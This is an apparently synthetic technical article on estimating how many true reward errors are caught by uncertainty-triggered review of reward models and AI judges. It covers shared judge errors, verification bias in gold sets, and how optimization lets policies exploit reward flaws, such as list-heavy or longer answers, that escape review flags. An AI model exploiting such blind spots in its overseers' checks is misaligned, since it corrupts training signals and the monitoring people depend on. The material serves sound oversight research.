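# Measuring how many true reward errors uncertainty-triggered review catches

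## Reward errors, uncertainty flags and the recall of review

Uncertainty-triggered review is a way to check the automated judgments that developers use to train and rank AI models. A scoring system judges many model responses, a rule flags the judgments that look doubtful, and a person or a stronger model checks only those. The method's recall is the share of all wrong judgments that the rule flags. Recall is hard to measure because some wrong judgments look certain, so nobody checks them.

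The judgments come from reward models, AI judges or automatic checkers. A reward model is a language model trained, usually on pairs of responses with one marked as better, to give a response a numerical score for quality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list its uses in *RewardBench 2*. Developers mainly use reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that score highly, but also to filter training data and to choose among candidate answers. An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions or a rubric and returns a verdict or a rating. An automatic checker compares an answer with a key or runs a program against tests.

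Better judges cost more. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured a fee of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 4 cents for JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. They therefore accepted JEV's confident verdicts and passed the rest to GPT-6. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model first and turned to an AI judge when the reward model was uncertain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a scheme in which an uncertain judge first searches the web, and only the verdicts that stay uncertain go to human review.

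### What counts as a reward error

A reward error is a reward judgment that is wrong according to the item's gold label, which is the most reliable verdict available on that item. The items that have gold labels form the gold set. What counts as "wrong" depends on the form of the reward.

For a pair of responses, the gold label marks the better one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, counts a judgment as false when the better response does not score strictly higher, so an exact tie is an error. Li and colleagues instead give a tie half credit. They also showed each pair to the judges in both orders, and JEV's verdict changed with the order on 95 of 1,850 pairs. Anyone counting errors therefore has to decide in advance whether an item is a pair or one presentation of a pair.

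*RewardBench 2* has four responses per prompt, one of them correct, and counts an error when a wrong response gets the highest score. A random guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. Some prompts instead have several correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. For these, an error occurs when a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one, so scoring "red" above "green" is not an error.

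Counting errors in scalar scores requires a tolerance, the smallest gap from the correct score that counts as an error. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges mark 224 real high-school exam answers and counted a failure when the mark differed from the expert's by at least a set number of points. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was 62.3% at one point, 28.7% at two, 12.6% at three and 2.2% at five. They used two points as the main threshold because a gap of that size usually means the judge missed or over-rewarded a substantive step. A second human marker, working on 50 of the answers, never differed from the first by two points or more but gave a different mark on 18% of them, so a one-point tolerance would also count ordinary disagreement between experts as error. If a flag catches large errors more readily than small ones, a wider tolerance also raises its recall, even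 though the flag has not changed.

A scalar error also requires a scale. Xu and colleagues point out that reward models trained on comparisons do not have one, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards does not change any preference between two responses to that prompt. For these models, only the pairwise definition is usable.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides errors in pass/fail rewards into false positives, which reward an incorrect response, and false negatives, which reject a correct one. Both are measured against the reward that the designer intends, so a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters. The false positive rate is a share of incorrect responses and the false negative rate is a share of correct ones, so the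 overall error rate depends on how many responses are correct. In one study the survey cites, an AI verifier passed 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of mathematics problems. Its overall error rate would be 24.9% if half of the responses were correct and 17.9% if 90% were.

Errors of this type can repeat, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses this point and cites an audit in which 25–28.5% of coding tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The share of judgments in error can differ from this share of tasks, because it depends on how often the model in training submits wrong programs that the tests accept.

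### The common flags

An uncertainty flag is a rule that sends a judgment to review when a signal of doubt passes a threshold. Different signals require different inputs.

Ensemble variance requires several scores for the same response. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points, or attach several small scoring heads to one shared model, and take the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose three members give response A the scores 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, and response B the scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and B has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

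The reward margin requires only one model. It is the difference between that model's two scores, here 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for turning scores into preferences, the probability that A is better is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. A margin near zero gives a probability near 50%, so pairs are flagged when their margin is below a chosen threshold.

*RewardUQ* combines the two signals by drawing a confidence interval around each response's mean, extending β standard deviations to either side, and treating a judgment as unconfident when the intervals overlap. With β = 1, the intervals run from 1.1 to 1.7 and from 0.4 to 0.8, so the judgment passes without review. With β = 2, they run from 0.8 to 2.0 and from 0.2 to 1.0, so it goes to review. This is equivalent to flagging a pair when its margin is no larger than β times the sum of the two standard deviations,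 so β works as the threshold.

Xu and colleagues object to measuring uncertainty by the variance of scores given to responses separately. Two ensemble members can rank every pair identically but have scores that differ by a constant on some prompt, which produces variance even though they agree on the ranking. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a training penalty that keeps scores centered around zero. Xu and colleagues avoid it by training a model directly on pairs, with an uncertainty estimate that grows with the distance between a new pair and the training data. They use that distance, rather than how close the verdict is, to decide which comparisons go to a stronger judge, because the judge may add little when human preferences are divided.

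Disagreement within a panel of AI judges gives a signal similar to disagreement within an ensemble. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measure it by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest ratings by the width of the scale. On a five-point scale, their threshold of 0.30 picks out responses whose highest and lowest ratings are more than 1.2 points apart. They drop those responses from the training update, but the same rule could send them to a reviewer. Any flag that depends on disagreement misses errors that all members share.

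Confidence can be computed from a single judge's output. Li and colleagues use the largest probability that the judge assigns to any label. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, ask a judge whether an answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For ratings, Liu and colleagues compute 1/(1 + variance) from the probabilities over the possible ratings. A judge with all its probability on 4 has confidence 1, and a judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has confidence 0.5. Badshah and colleagues note that when a provider does not expose probabilities, one can put the same question to the judge repeatedly and measure how consistent the verdicts are.

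The cut-off can be a fixed value or a fixed quota. Li and colleagues set a value in advance, which sent 25% of pairs to GPT-6 on RewardBench, a general test of preference judgments, and 65% on JudgeBench, a harder test of objective correctness. Gulati and Wunder instead fixed the number of reviews and selected the lowest-scoring items, breaking ties at random. Under a quota, only the order of the scores matters, so a judge whose probabilities are all too high can still yield a good flag.

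### A worked population

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 reward judgments, a flag sends 10,000 to review, and 30% of those are wrong. Of the 90,000 unflagged judgments, 3% are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Unflagged | 2,700 | 87,300 | 90,000 |
| Total | 5,700 | 94,300 | 100,000 |

*RewardUQ* sorts its results into the same four cells, which it calls confident true, confident false, unconfident true and unconfident false. The 2,700 confident false judgments are the missed errors, and the overall error rate is 5,700 in 100,000, or 5.7%.

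Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, which is 3,000 of 10,000, or 30%. Flag recall is the share of all reward errors that the flag sends to review, which is 3,000 of 5,700, or 52.6%. The term "recall" comes from information retrieval, where Zhang and Zhang (2018) define it as the fraction of all relevant documents that a system retrieves. In medical testing, the same ratio is called sensitivity.

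The residual error rate is the share of unflagged items that are reward errors, here 2,700 of 90,000, or 3%. Gulati and Wunder call it residual risk, and Badshah and colleagues call the error rate among accepted verdicts the false discovery rate. The counterpart in legal document search, where software sorts files for lawyers, is the elusion rate. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* defines it as the percentage of uncoded documents predicted to be non-relevant that are actually relevant.

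Reviewers may not correct every flagged error, so the catch rate is flag recall multiplied by the share of flagged errors they correct. If they correct 80%, they fix 2,400 errors, and the catch rate is 0.8 × 52.6% = 42.1%. The other 600 flagged errors and the 2,700 missed ones leave 3,300 errors in the population. This assumes that reviewers introduce no errors into the 7,000 correct judgments they also see.

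A flag that chose 10,000 items at random would have an expected recall of 10% and an expected precision of 5.7%. The flag in the example does about 5.3 times better on both. The improvement is always the same for both measures, because recall divided by the share reviewed equals precision divided by the overall error rate. The review budget also limits recall. With 5,000 reviews, even a perfect flag could catch only 5,000 of the 5,700 errors, a recall of 87.7%.

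Studies often summarize a flag by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgment has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC equals, up to a fixed rescaling, the recall averaged over every possible budget from no review to full review. At an error rate of 5.7%, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to an average recall of 83%. Recall at a 10% budget can be far lower, and it can differ between two flags with the same AUROC.

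### Why reviewed items give precision only

The review log of this system contains 10,000 items, 3,000 of them wrong, which is enough to compute precision. Recall also needs the number of missed errors, and the log contains no unflagged items. The same log is compatible with very different populations:

| Error rate among unflagged items | Missed errors | Precision | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|
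| 0.3% | 270 | 30% | 91.7% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 30% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 30% | 25.0% |

Without gold labels on any of the 90,000 unflagged items, recall could be anywhere from 3.2%, if all of them were wrong, to 100%, if none were. More review of flagged items does not narrow that range.

Medicine has the same gap. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer (Cronin and Vickers, 2008, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*).

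The training record cannot replace the missing labels either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning on pass/fail checks, assuming the checker never rejects a correct response. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The prompts, responses, rewards and everything computed from them have the same probability distribution in both cases, so no monitor with this record alone can distinguish the two. The theorem rules out only a guarantee made without further knowledge. An uncertainty signal may still track errors well in practice, but measuring how well requires gold labels.

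### The residual-error identity

Flag recall and the residual error rate describe the same missed errors, once as a share of all errors and once as a share of all unflagged items. Gulati and Wunder state the link for model answers that a judge has screened, and the count is the same for reward judgments:

residual error rate = overall error rate × (1 − flag recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

In a population of N items, there are N × overall error rate × (1 − flag recall) missed errors and N × (1 − share reviewed) unflagged items. Dividing the first count by the second gives the identity. For the worked population, the result is 0.057 × (1 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.027 / 0.90 = 0.03, which matches the 3% in the table. At full review, no unflagged items remain, so the residual error rate is undefined.

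If the overall error rate and the share of items reviewed are known, recall and the residual error rate can each be calculated from the other, so a report that gives both provides only one piece of evidence. The residual error rate can also be low when the flag is poor. In a population where only 1% of judgments are wrong, a random flag on 10% of items catches a tenth of the errors but leaves a residual error rate of about 1%, a third of the figure in the worked population. Gulati and Wunder therefore advise comparing residual rates only between flags on the same population.

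The identity still requires labels on unflagged items, because the overall error rate on its right-hand side includes the missed errors. Suppose the operator of the worked system took an error rate of 4% from a benchmark. The operator would then expect 4,000 errors in total and, with 3,000 flagged, report a recall of 75% when the true recall is 52.6%.

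## Why confident reward errors escape the flag

The 2,700 missed errors in the worked example are wrong judgments whose measured uncertainty was too low to trigger review. When the flag relies on disagreement within an ensemble or panel, it misses such errors because the members make some of the same mistakes. A shared mistake shifts their average score without increasing their disagreement.

### Shared and judge-specific error

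In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) consider any group of reward models or AI judges whose scores are on a common scale. They treat each judge's score for a response as the sum of the response's true quality, an error shared by all the judges, and an error specific to that judge.

Suppose response A has a true quality of 6 and response B a true quality of 5. The table shows how three judges might score them if most of the judges' error is shared, and if all of it is judge-specific.

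| Type of error | Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared | A | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Mostly shared | B | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Judge-specific | A | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Judge-specific | B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

When the judges' errors are mostly shared, all three underrate A by about 1 and overrate B by about 1. The average then ranks B above A, which is a reward error. Under the interval rule from *RewardUQ* with β = 2, A's interval runs from 4.8 to 5.2 and B's from 5.8 to 6.2. The intervals do not overlap, so nobody reviews the pair. When the errors are judge-specific, they cancel and the average ranks the pair correctly. The intervals overlap even with β = 1, so a reviewer spends time on a correct ranking.

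The general formulas assume that the shared and judge-specific errors are independent and that all judges are equally noisy. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. For J judges:

variance of the average's error = shared variance + judge-specific variance / J

expected disagreement = judge-specific variance × (J − 1) / J

The shared variance appears only in the first formula. If each judge's total error variance is 1, the shared variance equals the correlation between two judges' errors, and three judges give these values:

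| Error correlation | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Between the first row and the last, the average becomes much less accurate while disagreement falls to a tenth of its starting value. Adding judges reduces only the judge-specific part of the error. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 3 judges to 30 lowers the variance of the average's error from 0.67 to 0.52, and it stays above 0.5 however many judges are added. A common summary is the effective number of judges, J / (1 + (J − 1) × correlation), which is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.5.

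Some disagreement is also harmless, such as the constant offsets between members' scores that Xu and colleagues object to. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and measured how much of their disagreement was of this kind. On reasoning prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the better response averaged 4.71 on a 1–20 scale, but the variance of the score difference between the better and worse responses averaged only 0.09. On chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so there the models also disagreed about how the responses compared. A flag based on the variance of raw scores would have sent many reasoning pairs to review even though the models hardly differed on how the responses compared.

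### The identification limit

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores, whether it uses disagreement or another statistic, can find their shared error without further assumptions. Their argument takes any set of shifts, one for each response to a prompt, that average to zero. It adds each shift to the response's true quality and subtracts it from every judge's error on that response. Each score is the sum of true quality and error, so the scores and the differences between judges stay the same even though the shared error has changed.

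In the pair with mostly shared error, the judges gave A about 5 and B about 6, but the true qualities were 6 and 5. If the true qualities had instead been 5 and 6, the same six scores would have had no shared error, and the ensemble's ranking would have been correct. Someone who has only the scores therefore cannot tell whether this judgment is a reward error.

The same holds for a whole population, so one set of scores on the unflagged judgments is compatible with very different numbers of missed errors. Adding judges does not remove the ambiguity, because the argument holds for any number of them. Moya and colleagues' theorem about pass/fail training records has a similar form.

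Afrin and Shihab name two ways past the limit. One is to assume some structure, such as a statistical model of how shared errors arise, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. The other is to measure quality from outside the ensemble, which for flag recall means getting gold labels on unflagged items. Another AI judge can supply the outside labels only if it does not share the ensemble's mistakes, and random noise in its verdicts also distorts the estimate.

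### Early tests on reward models

The limit shows that agreement cannot prove a judgment correct, but disagreement might still track errors closely in practice. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) was among the first papers to test this for language models. Gleave and Irving made several copies of one pretrained model and gave each copy a new random final layer. They then trained each copy on a random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries, counting each comparison in that half double.

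They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. They drew random comparisons in groups of 16 and kept the one in each group on which the members' predicted preferences varied most, until they had 4,096. Reward models trained on these comparisons were not significantly more accurate than models trained on a random selection.

A second experiment tested the uncertainty estimates directly. Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human feedback, treated its preference probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them to train the ensemble. They could then calculate the ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that variance ranked the comparisons exactly by error. The ensemble's averaged probabilities were still well calibrated, so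 good calibration did not guarantee a good flag. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Their test covered only summaries, and a rank correlation does not give the recall at any threshold.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested more diverse ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining were more robust than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models.

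Even so, they found five flaws that every member of the more diverse ensembles rewarded. Each appeared when they trained a policy, the model that writes the responses, to score well:

- Answers from a helpful assistant turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data had this format, compared with roughly 50% after training against the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and they also copied longer passages from the post.
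- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter, and they left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these confident errors to where the responses lie relative to the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. Far from the training data, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training can move a policy's responses into that region.

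### How much error current judges share

Judges from different companies still tend to make errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave 400 preference pairs from RewardBench to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three judges were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five smaller open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.20.

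The errors of the leading models were almost unrelated to those of the smaller models, with a correlation of 0.07. A smaller judge might therefore disagree with some of the mistakes that leading judges share. But the smaller judges were right only 66% of the time, so many of their disagreements would send correct judgments to review.

Some studies report enough counts to calculate the recall of a simple flag that sends an item to review whenever any panel member dissents. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the gold label. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was wrong on 280 items. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about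 29 of those, so the flag would catch about 251 of the 280 errors, a recall of about 90%. However, it would send 681 of the 1,000 items to review, and a random sample of that size would be expected to catch 68% of the errors.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, examined panels of models that each solve a problem once. Liu defines the "shared-error floor" as the share of problems on which all members give the same wrong answer. It is a floor because no signal based on agreement can find these cases. Dividing it by the panel's error rate gives the share of errors that the dissent flag would miss.

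| Benchmark | Panel wrong | Unanimous and wrong | Recall of a flag on any dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | 3.0% | 95% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 4.4% | 0.4% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad math) | 26.6% | 4.0% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 54.2% | 14.3% | 74% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 48% |

On GSM8K the floor is low, but the panel makes so few errors overall that unanimous errors are about half of them. Recall can therefore be poor even when the floor is low, just as it can be when the residual error rate is low.

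Liu's formula for the floor also suggests that reward judgments are a harder case than open-ended problems. It multiplies the probability that all M members are wrong by s^M, where s is the chance that a member who errs gives the most common wrong answer. A math problem can have many different wrong answers, which makes s small. MMLU-Pro offers ten options, so wrong answers coincide more often. If ties are excluded, a judgment about which of two responses is better has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the members agree whenever they all err.

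A panel of AI judges can agree on the same wrong verdict that a single judge gives confidently, so neither confidence nor agreement flags the error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 84 errors that one judge, Decider Choice, made with high confidence. Three other AI judges repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts on these items, compared with an expected 120.7. Asking those three judges for a second opinion would have exposed few of the errors. Unclear gold labels do not explain all such cases. In a similar sample of confident errors by the judge JEV, 12 came from the medical benchmark HealthBench, and physicians were unanimous on 11 of those.

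### Where disagreement does predict errors

In some settings, disagreement among models predicts errors well. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared the resulting estimates with real surveys. An estimate counted as invalid if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points. Disagreement among the models predicted invalid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87 for the difference between two countries and 0.71 for the percentage within one country.

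Zerhoudi attributes the gap to errors the models share. Shared error accounted for 58% of the variance in the models' errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's cancels the constant part, and the remaining error shows up more as disagreement. To test this, Zerhoudi estimated the constant error from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error for those five fell from 0.194 to 0.129, but disagreement did not change because the correction shifted all six models' estimates equally.

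Comparing two responses to one prompt also involves taking the difference between their scores, so an error that raises both scores equally cancels. Disagreement about the ranking should therefore be more informative than disagreement about a single score. But a shared bias toward long answers or lists does not cancel when only one response is long or contains a list.

Even with an AUROC of 0.87, the flag missed many errors. Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement to human assessment. The survey data clearly contradicted 32% of all comparisons and 25% of those not sent, so the flag caught about 38% of the clearly invalid comparisons. A perfect flag that sent the same number of comparisons would have caught about 62%.

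### How optimization can lower recall

All of these figures describe fixed sets of items. In practice, a reward is also used to select responses, which favors the ones it overrates. In the simplest form of selection, best-of-K, a system draws K responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score across judges. Averaging removes much of the error specific to each judge, so when a response wins because it is overrated, the cause is usually an error the judges share.

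If three judges have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5, and all candidates are equally good, the judges' average overrates the winner by an expected 0.46 with 2 candidates and 1.69 with 32. Three quarters of that is error the judges share. Expected disagreement on the winner is 0.33 in both cases, because with normal errors the average's error is independent of the spread around it. In this simple model, disagreement would not predict the average's error even without selection. Real flags do better partly because judges disagree more on hard items, where their average is also less accurate. Optimization adds errors that do not come from difficulty and need not cause any disagreement.

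If optimization doubled the missed errors in the worked example's population from 2,700 to 5,400 and left the flagged items unchanged, flag recall would fall from 52.6% to 35.7%, but the review log would still show 3,000 errors in 10,000 items.

Training can also hide an error that the flag could have caught earlier. *TRUER* (2026) describes a model that gives 32 answers to a problem and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. If 18 answers are wrong in the same way and 10 are correct, training makes the wrong answer more likely. At first, a flag on low agreement could catch the error, since only 56% of the answers match. After repeated updates, the wrong answer may dominate, and agreement is then too high to trigger the flag.

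Training the policy against a single reward model can have the opposite effect. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such training made their reward models disagree more about the policy's responses, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. The policy had learned to exploit one model's mistakes that the others did not share, so a flag that compares several models could catch more of these errors. This advantage shrinks when the policy trains against the ensemble's average.

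Afrin and Shihab measured how error grows with search in a best-of-K audit. A small language model wrote responses to 120 prompts, and a stronger reward model outside the ensemble was the reference for quality. For each prompt, they recorded the most that the ensemble overrated any of the K candidates.

| Candidates (K) | One judge | Average of two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 0.440 |
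| 8 | 0.794 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 1.002 | 0.898 |
| 32 | 1.164 | 1.018 |

The two-judge figure rose almost sixfold between 2 and 32 candidates. It is an upper limit on the error of the response the ensemble selects, because the most overrated candidate is not always the one selected. The reference was also a learned judge, so part of the measured error may come from the reference itself.

Another audit used grade-school math problems, where an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the known one. Among 32 candidate answers, the one with the highest average score from five judges was correct on 10% of the test problems. On a further 26.7%, the candidates included a correct answer, but a wrong one scored higher. Averaging still helped, because five judges together overrated the selected answer less than single judges did.

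Afrin and Shihab did not measure flag recall. Their audits show that search exposes larger errors, but not how many of those errors a disagreement flag would miss. Measuring that requires gold labels on unflagged responses from the optimized policy, because recall measured on earlier responses may no longer apply once the data changes.

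## How a gold set chosen by uncertainty inflates recall

Reviewers produce gold labels whenever they check flagged items, so the review log is the easiest gold set for a developer to get. Recall computed from this log is too high because the log omits most of the errors that the flag missed. The same bias occurs, but is harder to notice, when developers choose items to label using any signal that tends to agree with the flag.

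### Gold labels on flagged items only

The naive estimate of recall is the share of errors in the gold set that the flag caught. If only flagged items have gold labels, the gold set in the worked example contains 3,000 errors, all of them flagged, and naive recall is 100%. Even a flag that picks items at random gets this result if it catches at least one error. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (Broemeling, 2011) uses the term "extreme verification bias" for the medical equivalent, in which only patients who test positive get the definitive test. The usual corrections do not work here because they need the disease rate among at least some patients who tested negative.

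With such a gold set, recall could still be anywhere from 3.2% to 100%, the same range the review log allowed. Raising the lower bound requires an assumption about the unflagged items. If they are wrong no more often than flagged items, the flag missed at most 27,000 errors and recall is at least 10%. But flagging items at random would also have an expected recall of 10%, so this assumption only rules out a flag that is worse than chance.

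A few labels on unflagged items hardly narrow the range of possible recall if the operator doesn't know how those items were chosen. Suppose the operator finds old gold labels for 100 unflagged items, 3 of which are wrong. The number of missed errors could still be anything from 3 to 89,903, and recall anything from 3.2% to 99.9%. To narrow the range further, the operator needs a reason to think these 100 items resemble the other 89,900, such as knowing that they were selected at random.

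### Unequal sampling rates

Suppose developers draw gold items at random within each group, but at different rates. The expected numbers of errors in the gold set are:

flagged errors found = all flagged errors × sampling rate of flagged items

missed errors found = all missed errors × sampling rate of unflagged items

Naive recall is the first number divided by the sum of both. The bias is easier to see in the odds of recall, which are recall / (1 − recall), or the number of flagged errors per missed error. Dividing the first line by the second gives:

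naive odds of recall = true odds of recall × (sampling rate of flagged items / sampling rate of unflagged items)

In the worked example, the uncertainty trigger flags 3,000 errors and misses 2,700, so the true odds are 3,000 / 2,700, or 1.11. The gold set has 900 labels on flagged items and 100 on unflagged ones, which gives sampling rates of 9% and 0.11%, a ratio of 81. It should contain about 270 flagged errors and 3 missed ones. The naive odds are then 90, and naive recall is 270 / 273 = 98.9%, although true recall is 52.6%.

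The next table shows how the result depends on the way the operator divides 1,000 labels between the two groups.

| Labels on flagged items | Labels on unflagged items | Ratio of sampling rates | Expected flagged errors | Expected missed errors | Naive recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 1 | 30 | 27 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 500 | 9 | 150 | 15 | 90.9% |
| 900 | 100 | 81 | 270 | 3 | 98.9% |
| 990 | 10 | 891 | 297 | 0.3 | 99.9% |

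A gold set split evenly between flagged and unflagged items samples flagged items at nine times the rate of unflagged ones. Naive recall is right only when the gold set has the same proportion of flagged items as the population.

Even a useless flag can produce a high naive recall. If a flag picked its 10,000 items at random, flagged and unflagged items would have the same error rate. With 900 of the 1,000 gold labels on flagged items, about 90% of the errors in the gold set would be flagged, so naive recall would be about 90% instead of the true 10%. Naive recall is therefore evidence of a good flag only if it exceeds the flagged share of the gold set.

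Precision and the residual error rate do not have this problem, because each uses only one of the two groups. In the gold set with 900 and 100 labels, they are 270 / 900 = 30% and 3 / 100 = 3%, both correct. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) reports the same for medical tests, where the corresponding measures need little or no adjustment. The gold set understates specificity, the share of correct judgments left unflagged, which is 92.6% in the population but 97 / 727 = 13.3% in the gold set. If the sampling rates are known, dividing each count by its group's sampling rate corrects both recall and specificity.

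### Less visible routes to the same bias

When items within a group are not selected at random, the formula still holds as long as the two rates are the share of flagged errors and the share of missed errors that get gold labels. A gold set can therefore be biased even if nobody consulted the flag when choosing it.

A gold set chosen by a second uncertainty signal can inflate recall. Suppose the flag uses ensemble disagreement, and developers label the items on which a separate AI judge has low confidence. Ambiguous items tend to trigger both signals. If the gold set includes 20% of the flagged errors but only 2% of the missed ones, it contains 600 flagged errors and 54 missed ones, so naive recall is 600/654, or 91.7%.

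Labeling only the items on which judges disagree also inflates recall. A developer might compare each reward judgment with an AI judge's verdict and have a person label only the items where the two differ. Errors that the reward model and the judge share then never get a gold label, and confident errors are often shared. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, other AI judges disagreed with a confident wrong verdict only 13% of the time. If the judge disagreed with 13% of the missed errors and 80% of the flagged ones, naive recall would be about 87%.

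Developers may also inherit a gold set from active learning, in which a model's output helps determine which examples people label for its training. In uncertainty sampling, a simple form of active learning, people label the examples closest to the model's decision boundary. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) explain in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that the resulting sample is biased toward the model used to select it. They studied whether another model can learn from such a sample, but the bias also affects evaluation.

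Dasgupta and Hsu described the "missed cluster problem" in 2008. If the first labeled examples all come from two groups near the model's current decision boundary, the model keeps selecting examples there for labeling, and its errors on a group farther away go undetected. For a reward model, such a group could be the long lists that every ensemble member overrated in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. A gold set inherited from an earlier model with the same weakness would contain few of these errors, so a new flag that misses them would seem to have high recall.

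Importance-weighted active learning avoids part of this problem. It gives every example a known selection probability above zero and weights each selected example by one divided by that probability. A gold set chosen this way can support an unbiased estimate of recall if the probabilities were saved. Weighting cannot correct for confident items that the selection rule had no chance of choosing.

Hard-example mining, which collects items that earlier models got wrong, can inflate measured recall if it searches among close calls and lower it if it searches for confident mistakes. A low-confidence flag would have a recall of 0% on a set made up entirely of confident errors. If a mined set contained 1% of the flagged errors and 5% of the missed ones, naive recall in the worked example would be 18%.

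Bias can also come from how people label items after choosing them. *Verification bias* (O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of a blood test for deep vein thrombosis. Patients who tested positive had an ultrasound scan, but those who tested negative had only three months of routine follow-up, during which a clot could resolve unnoticed. An AI developer does something similar when it sends flagged items to experts and relies on user complaints for the rest. If experts found every flagged error and complaints exposed a fifth of the missed ones, naive recall would be 85%.

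Experts may also look harder at an item if they know the flag selected it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) calls this effect diagnostic review bias. Hiding the flag from the people who assign gold labels prevents it.

### Tuning and scoring on the same labels

Even a randomly chosen gold set inflates recall if developers use it both to set the flag's threshold and to measure recall. Pavlou and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen after seeing the data can make a medical test look better than it is, especially in small studies.

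Suppose a random gold set contains 10 errors, and a developer lowers the threshold until the flag catches 9 of them. The measured recall is 90%, and the threshold equals the uncertainty score of the ninth most uncertain error. The 10 scores divide the scale into 11 intervals, and a new error is equally likely to fall into any of them. Nine of the intervals lie above the threshold, so the expected recall on new errors is 9/11, or 82%. In general, if the developer tunes the threshold to catch k of n errors, the measured recall is k / n, but the expected recall on new errors is k / (n + 1). If the flag catches 90 of 100 errors, the expected recall is 89.1% rather than 90%, so the bias from tuning a single threshold is small when the gold set contains many errors.

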